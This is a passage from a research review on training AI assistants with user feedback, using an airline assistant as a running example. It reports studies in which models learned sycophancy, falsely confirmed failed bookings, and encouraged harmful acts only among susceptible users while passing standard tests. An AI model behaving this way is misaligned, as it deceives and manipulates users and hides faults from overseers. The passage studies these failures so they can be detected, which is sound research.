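These results may not carry over to a commercial assistant. The models were very small, with 0.6 billion or 1.7 billion parameters, and every user was simulated. In the shop, the models learned little except to complete a purchase. An untrained model bought something on 19% of the test tasks and a model trained on true outcomes did so on 99%, but the average quality of a purchase fell from 67 to 63. Learning to press "Buy Now" may be much easier to undo in one night than the ability to explain fare rules. The third reader's low error rate also overstates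 its accuracy, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers shopper's message.

### Customers who could not see the outcome

The simulated shoppers always knew whether the purchase was right. For the last experiment, Kongsilp moved the models to τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. In τ²-bench, the customer sees the conversation but not the database. The models practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days.

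The reader interpreted these customers' thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it chose as lessons were failures. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and called the result perfect. Over the 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% overall and from 25% to 2% on airline tasks. The smaller model declined less, which Kongsilp attributes to how little it learned.

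Training on true outcomes also lowered the larger model's overall success rate, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its success rate on those tasks rose from 28% to 35%, but its rate on telephone-support tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. This is only weak evidence, because there were three runs per condition, small tests and no untrained runs for comparison. Still, the airline's assistant could plausibly have the same problem. If most of its successes are simple questions about baggage, training on them could make it worse at group bookings.

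### OpenAI's update of April 2025

In the customer-service runs, users rewarded failures because the users lacked information. Users can also reward a worse answer when they can see all of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

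The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the effect of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thinks users' ratings probably made this worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

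Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version for comparison, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response over the testers' doubts and later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

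The A/B test was a poor safeguard partly because, like Meta's live test of Love reactions, it measured the same kind of ratings that training had rewarded. User feedback was more useful after the release, when OpenAI monitored it along with other signals over the weekend and recognised the fault.

This account doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed, since OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't publish separate results for each change. The harm also appeared after a single update, so it didn't depend on many rounds of learning.

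### Training on approval alone

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of approval by using simulated users. They started with a safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on those ratings with KTO, the method for single ratings. They then repeated the cycle with the new version.

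One of their four settings closely resembles the airline's false confirmation. A user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a poor rating when the assistant mentioned the error. During training, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Lang and colleagues' analysis predicts this result. The starting model almost never behaved this way, so the feedback created the fault.

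In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. At first all the users approved when the chatbot encouraged them, and it learned to do so. The researchers then made the test more realistic by having only 2% of users approve. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised the 2% from background information that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers got similar results without telling the chatbot that these users were gullible.

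The sensible ratings from 98% of users would outweigh the rest if the model had to treat everyone alike. But a model that can tell users apart earns the most approval by treating them differently. This is hard for a developer to notice, because a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none with the susceptible 2% of users.

Williams and colleagues point out that hired raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model in standard RLHF usually has no information about who will rate its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on the average rater. An assistant in use may have access to a user's whole conversation, and possibly a stored memory of earlier ones. In this respect, training on users' feedback is riskier than standard RLHF, the method it is supposed to improve on.

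The harmful behaviour also appeared in models from another family with up to 27 billion parameters. But the researchers chose settings where they expected approval to reward bad answers, and they wrote the users to fit those settings. The experiments are good evidence of what training does when such users exist, but they don't provide an estimate of how many there are.

### Do people rate sycophantic answers higher?

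Experiments suggest that many people prefer answers that endorse their actions to neutral or critical ones. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two models, only one of which endorsed what they had done. Those who talked to the endorsing model rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, but they were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Another 804 people read answers about an invented dispute. Those who read endorsing answers also rated them 9% higher in quality, and they were 28% less willing to make amends.

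In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants and choose one to continue with. One assistant affirmed their views, one challenged them and one was neutral, and 54.6% of people chose the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

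The same project followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those using the affirming assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful than those using the neutral one did, and they felt increasingly understood. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their dealings with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). If the assistant was harming them, three weeks of use did not lead them to rate it worse.

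Other results suggest that the preference has a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people make decisions about matters such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Before some of the decisions, they chatted with an ordinary assistant or with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary assistant was already one-sided, with 62% of its arguments supporting what the person was inclined to do, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. People found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on the rating scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference was not significant at the 5% level.

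Naveed and Fain's comparison also showed no reward for going beyond the default. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. The default version was hardly neutral, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one standard test. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have objected to bluntness more than to disagreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people associate an excited tone with good qualities in an assistant, but not an obsequious one.

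These studies are consistent if approval rises as an assistant moves from candid to fairly agreeable, then levels off or falls slightly. Current assistants may already be near the point where it levels off. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 other models and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, which is some evidence that flattery doesn't keep increasing. But levelling off wouldn't keep the airline's refund advice accurate, because an assistant that corrects a customer's mistake is on the candid side, where more agreement raises ratings the most. We also can't infer much about a susceptible minority from an average preference.

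### How a slight preference grows

Repeated training can turn a small preference into a large change in behavior. Suppose customers prefer an agreeable wrong answer to the correct one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong answer's reward is then higher by log(55/45) = 0.20. With β = 1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.20) = 1.22. An assistant that initially gives the wrong answer 10% of the time will give it 12% of the time after one round, an increase a developer could easily miss.

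The result depends on which model the penalty measures distance from. If it measures from the latest version in each round, the odds of the wrong answer grow by the same factor every time, and its share reaches 45% after ten rounds and 86% after twenty. If it always measures from the original model, the share stays at 12% however often the developer repeats the training. But measuring from the original model also limits useful changes, including the correction of the date fault.

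The calculation assumes that customers' preference stays at 55% however agreeable the assistant becomes, but the user studies give some reason to expect it to weaken.

### Mixing in other rewards

A developer can make approval only part of the reward. At OpenAI, the main reward apparently limited approval's influence until the April update weakened that reward. At Meta, giving Love reactions a smaller weight led to fewer needless goodbyes.

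Williams and colleagues tried a related remedy, adding examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. The harmful behaviour did not fall much, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The models did score better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

Another reward probably helps only if it can detect the error in question. In the earlier example, customers valued a confirmation at 9.25 points and an honest report of failure at 2. Suppose the airline adds a database check that gives the honest report 10 points and a false confirmation 0, and weights customers' ratings by w and the check by 1 − w. The honest report then scores 2w + 10(1 − w) and the false confirmation 9.25w, so the honest report scores higher as long as w is below 0.58. But if the added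 reward measures only politeness, both replies may get the same score from it, and the false confirmation stays ahead whenever customers' ratings have any weight. General safety examples about other subjects may have failed for a similar reason.

### Keeping the judge fixed

When a model judges its own work, each update also changes the judge. Kongsilp avoided this by keeping the separate reader's parameters fixed during a run. On 302 recorded reactions, the first version was right 82.6% of the time at the start and 82.8% two weeks later.

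Freezing a judge keeps it from getting worse, but it can still be wrong. The reader that caused three runs to collapse was frozen. A larger judge may not be enough either. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled reactions for the readers mislabelled about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic messages as approval, even though it had written them itself. A fixed judge also makes the same errors in every round, so with repeated training the system has more chances to learn to exploit them.

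A judge can also remove bad examples before training instead of scoring every example. Williams and colleagues used another language model to look for harmful conversations and tried several ways of keeping them out of the training data. Filtering helped in some settings and backfired in others, and no method was clearly best.

### Asking after the consequences are known

People can judge advice better once they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a chatbot that helped simulated shoppers choose among three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shoppers had to ask about them. The researchers scored each shopper's real benefit as −1 for buying a product without the feature the shopper needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price.

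When shoppers rated the chat straight away, their satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to them fell below zero. One shopper wanted a screen with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two products had it when none did. Liang and colleagues then trained another version on ratings that shoppers gave after learning whether the purchase met their needs. Satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the chatbot admitted that no product had 8K resolution. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed a similar pattern. The researchers also report that training on the later ratings improved both measures in a study with human participants.

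The method uses a model to simulate the outcome, so no one has to wait for the real one. The airline could use its fare rules to work out whether it would pay a refund, then show the rater that decision minutes after the chat. The simulation must not assume that the assistant's statements are true, or the assistant could improve its rating by making false promises.

This is the most promising remedy for errors that users welcome, but the evidence is narrow. A language model did the rating in training, and the researchers could simulate outcomes reliably because they knew every product's true features. Nobody has a comparable list of facts for advice about a quarrel with a friend. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that waiting is no substitute for simulation in such cases.

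### Checks before release

After the April update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, which had produced the only warning about that update.

A test for sycophancy helps only if the developer acts on the result. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy rate of 0.07 for the earlier Grok 4 and of 0.19 and 0.23 for the two versions of Grok 4.1. xAI had trained the new model to be less sycophantic, but it released both versions. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), early builds had won 64.78% of blind comparisons with the previous model on live traffic. Sycophancy may not be why they won, since the new model differed in many ways and its reward for style and personality came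 from other AI models, not from users' ratings. But a more sycophantic model can evidently still win a live preference test.

General tests can also miss the fault. The models that Williams and colleagues had trained to manipulate users often scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users were susceptible, any difference in scores disappeared. The researchers recommend tests built for the specific danger, using conversations like those in training. They exposed the targeting by giving a model two nearly identical conversations with different descriptions of the user's character. The airline could test its system with two conversations about the same failed booking, where only one passenger seems likely to check the confirmation.

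A regular test would also have stopped the sudden collapses in Kongsilp's shop, where scores fell to almost zero overnight. The experiment used its tests only for measurement, so each damaged model went on to produce the next day's data, but a developer could have gone back to the previous day's version. The slow decline would be harder to stop. Between day 14 and day 60, the four surviving runs with the strictest reader lost about one point a day, which is too little to stand out in a test of 50 tasks. Cursor releases a new version unless it is noticeably worse. If a rule like that compared each version only with the one before, it would let such a decline through. Comparing each version with the best earlier one would reveal the decline within a couple of weeks.

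## What evidence would establish the claim

If the airline trains its assistant on customers' feedback for three months and complaints fall by a fifth, the feedback may not be the cause. The holiday season may have ended, or customers may have learned to state their dates more carefully. Extra training on real requests may have helped by itself. The assistant may also have become better at keeping people content while making as many mistakes as before. A single experiment could rule out all of these explanations, but none of the studies described so far does.

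### Five versions of the assistant

The airline would start with five identical copies of its assistant and train four of them.

| Version | Extra training | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | The season or customers' growing experience caused the improvement |
| Offline | More recorded data or a better simulator, for the same money | Any training at that price would have helped as much |
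| Requests only | The live conversations without customers' reactions | Practice on real requests did the work |
| Shuffled | The live conversations with each reaction moved to another reply | Any rewards would have helped, whatever customers thought |
| Feedback | The live conversations with their real reactions | – |

If the feedback version beat the unchanged version, that would support only the weak form of the claim. To support the strong form, it must beat the offline version, and that result depends on how well the airline spends the offline version's budget. The airline should use a simulator fitted to its old chat logs, the kind that worked best for Suh and colleagues, or pay clerks to correct conversations. At $5 a conversation, $50,000 would buy 10,000 corrections. The feedback version's budget should include the software that collects reactions, the judge and the repeated training.

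### Removing the feedback and nothing else

Research on mathematics training shows why the airline needs the shuffled version. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, reports that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on a standard test after training with correct rewards and 21.4 points after training with random ones. Without the random-reward result, a developer would have credited the whole improvement to the content of the rewards.

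Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a 2025 mathematics competition. Researchers disagree about the cause. Qwen's training data may have included the test problems, since the model could reconstruct 54.6% of them from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The airline should therefore write its test conversations after the model's original training ended, and ideally repeat the experiment with a second model.

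*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes another cause. Even when a coin toss decides the reward, the prompt can bring out useful behaviour, and some of the random updates then reinforce that behaviour. Real customers' requests could have the same effect on the airline's assistant.

Shuffling must leave everything else the same. *MetaShare* (2026), which studies agents that learn from records of past failures, does this by exchanging real failure descriptions between records instead of inserting filler text. The descriptions keep their usual length, wording and place in the prompt, but no longer match the records they are attached to. The airline could likewise attach "No, the 19th" to another customer's conversation.

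Shuffling within each topic would be better still, because shuffling across all topics would also remove the tendency of refund conversations to get low ratings. If the airline exchanges reactions only between refund conversations, that tendency remains. A feedback version that does no better than this control has learned which topics annoy people, but little about how to respond.

In Meta's experiment with Love reactions, Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts, and the prompts for Love reactions came from real use. The baseline gave these reactions no weight. If it also trained without their prompts, it differed from the other versions in both reward and prompts, and comparing them could not isolate the effect of the reward.

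From the second round onwards, the versions hold different conversations, so the airline must choose whether to train them on the same conversations or each on its own. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) does both with a simple choice game. In one experiment, two copies of a model each produce their own answers and receive the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depend on its answers. In another, both copies train on identical answers that the researchers wrote in advance. The first experiment also has reference copies that do no reward learning. The airline would need the unchanged assistant as a similar reference, because if shuffled reactions damage an assistant, the feedback version can beat the shuffled one without having improved.

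### What to measure, and with whom

The main outcome used to judge the system must not be used to train it. Clerks who don't know which version they are reading could check a random sample of conversations for wrong dates. Booking records would reveal false confirmations, and fare rules would reveal wrong refund advice. If the airline already uses its booking records to reward the assistant, the evaluation needs another outcome, such as whether the passenger's ticket worked at the airport.

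A language model would be a risky substitute for the clerks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model compare pairs of revisions in which only one had fixed a known fault. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could repair the fault unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed the user's feedback. Such a judge would undercount the repairs that the claim is about. The model that predicted Love reactions at Meta was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

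The airline should also count visible, hidden and welcome errors separately. Suppose that, per 1,000 conversations, training on feedback cuts wrong dates (visible) from 40 to 20, while false confirmations (hidden) rise from 5 to 8 and wrong refund advice (welcome) rises from 10 to 16. The total falls by 20%, from 55 to 44, but the errors that customers can't see or don't mind rise by 60%, from 15 to 24.

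The customers in the test should be new, and the airline should randomly assign each person, not each conversation, to a version. Returning customers may have learned to work around the old assistant's faults, and those who disliked it most may have left. Using new customers also rules out the possibility that the assistant has only adapted to the people whose reactions trained it. The count must include people who give up halfway, because otherwise a version that drives dissatisfied customers away would look better.

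The test should continue for many rounds of updates, with new customers testing each version, because the simulated shopping assistants that did well for two weeks had faded by day 60. The airline should also wait until passengers have flown or received a refund decision, then check the outcome and ask them again about the chat. This excludes improvements that disappear once customers discover the truth.

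Before starting, the airline should write down what would count as success. A reasonable rule for the strong form of the claim is that the feedback version makes fewer visible errors than the offline version, without making more hidden or welcome ones.

### How many conversations the test needs

A common approximation for the number of conversations in each group is

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the starting error rate and d is the change to detect. The 16 is a rounded value that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

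Jackson and colleagues reported a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages. If that was a relative change from a starting rate of 10%, the new rate would be about 9.7%, and detecting the difference would take 16 × 0.09 / 0.003² = 160,000 conversations per group.

| Error rate before | Error rate after | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 580 |
| 10% | 9% | 14,400 |
| 10% | 9.7% | 160,000 |
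| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 64,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | about 640,000 |

An airline with 320 chats a day would need 1,000 days to detect a fall from 10% to 9.7% when comparing just two versions. In 90 days it could detect a fall from 10% to 9%. These figures assume that every conversation is independent. If each customer has three conversations and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the airline needs 1.4 times as many conversations, so detecting the smaller fall would take 224,000 per group instead of 160,000.

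Large companies can face the same limit. By the formula, Meta's test of Love reactions could reliably detect only changes of about 12.6% or more, and the middle version gained less than that.

A small developer can learn more from fewer people by asking them to choose between two replies shown side by side. Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants, which gave margins of error of about four percentage points. But such choices miss the same problems that ratings miss.

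Rare, serious errors are the hardest to measure in live use. If 3,000 conversations contain no false confirmations, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Testers need far fewer conversations if they make the booking system fail deliberately. Suppose the system fails in 1% of live conversations and the assistant then falsely confirms the booking 10% of the time. The overall rate is 0.1%, and testers would need about 64,000 live conversations per group to show that training has halved that rate. With a test copy of the booking system that always fails, they would need about 580 per group. The airline still needs its live records to find out how often the system fails and whether it fails in ways the test didn't include.

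### What old conversations can show

An airline too small for a live trial can use its logs to estimate how a new version of its dialogue system would have performed. This method, called off-policy evaluation, weights each logged outcome by the same ratio of new to old probabilities that corrects old data in training. It also works for outcomes other than customer ratings. If the log records whether each confirmation matched a booking, the airline can estimate the new version's rate of false confirmations.

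The method works best when the versions differ in a single decision. In the earlier example, where one decision changed, weighting halved the effective number of conversations. If ten independent decisions each changed as much, weighting would reduce 160,000 conversations to an effective number of about 156.

The problem is worse with a language model, because it seldom writes the same reply twice. The airline could group replies into types, such as asking for confirmation or searching immediately, and estimate the effect of changing how often the assistant uses each type. It would have to assume that the new version's replies of each type work about as well as the old version's. It could also have the live assistant choose at random between two acceptable moves in a small share of conversations, and record the probability of each choice. The airline could then use those conversations to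 estimate how well later versions that favour either move would perform.

Public chat logs usually lack these probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues considered estimating them by training a model to imitate the logged replies, but this made no meaningful difference to training results in preliminary experiments.

### Benchmarks with simulated users

Benchmarks of learning from feedback cost much less than live trials. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines 11 public datasets of legal, academic and general tasks. A system first works through four-fifths of its tasks, and a simulated user reacts with comments or actions such as "like" and "copy". The system then attempts the remaining fifth, so the score measures whether what it learned carries over to new tasks.

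Three programs designed to give language models a memory did not consistently beat a simple search through earlier conversations. They store information without changing the model's parameters, so we can infer little about training from this result. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025), GPT-4o advised simulated customers over ten episodes, and more informative feedback made no significant difference.

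A benchmark can also vary the quality of the feedback, which is difficult to do with real customers. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) withholds feedback on half the tasks, reduces it to a bare score or makes it deliberately wrong. The final test uses correct criteria throughout, so the bad feedback affects only what the agent learns.

But these benchmarks can't settle a claim about what simulators miss. If the simulated customers never change their minds after seeing the fares, the date fault never occurs, and a system that could have learned to correct it from real customers gets no credit. A high score is also inconclusive, because simulated customers may complain more often and more clearly than people do. A low score is more useful, because a method that can't learn from frequent, accurate feedback probably won't learn from occasional, muddled feedback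 either.

MemoryBench is also limited as evidence about hidden errors because, when a task has a known answer, the simulated user reacts according to how closely the system's answer matches it. The airline's customers couldn't react this way, since they can't see the booking database. Human annotators had trouble telling the simulated comments from real ones, but a comment can sound human and still draw on information that no customer has. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may bias the results.

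Much of the evidence against user feedback comes from users simulated by software. In *Learning through Discernment* and in Williams and colleagues' experiments, how often these users thanked an assistant for failing or approved of bad advice reflects the experimenters' choices rather than real customers' habits.

This objection is weaker against the case about hidden errors, because real customers can't see the database either. Experiments with human participants, including those by Cheng and colleagues, give better evidence than any simulation about whether people reward errors they welcome.

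The table shows which features of the proposed experiment the main studies have. Suh and colleagues' study includes the offline comparison system but no version that uses feedback. None of these studies includes a second verdict from real users after they learned the consequences.

| Study | Offline rival | Control without feedback | Independent outcome | Hidden or welcome errors counted | Several rounds | Who tested the result |
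|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gašić and colleagues (telephone line) | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Paid callers |
| Chen and colleagues (picture game) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Paid players |
| Suh and colleagues (writing) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Paid participants |
| Jin and colleagues (chat logs) | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Mostly simulated users |
| Han and colleagues (Love reactions) | No | Partly | No | No | No | Real users, assigned at random |
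| Jackson and colleagues (Composer) | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Real users, in an A/B test |
| *Learning through Discernment* (shop) | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Simulated users |
| Williams and colleagues (manipulation) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Simulated users |
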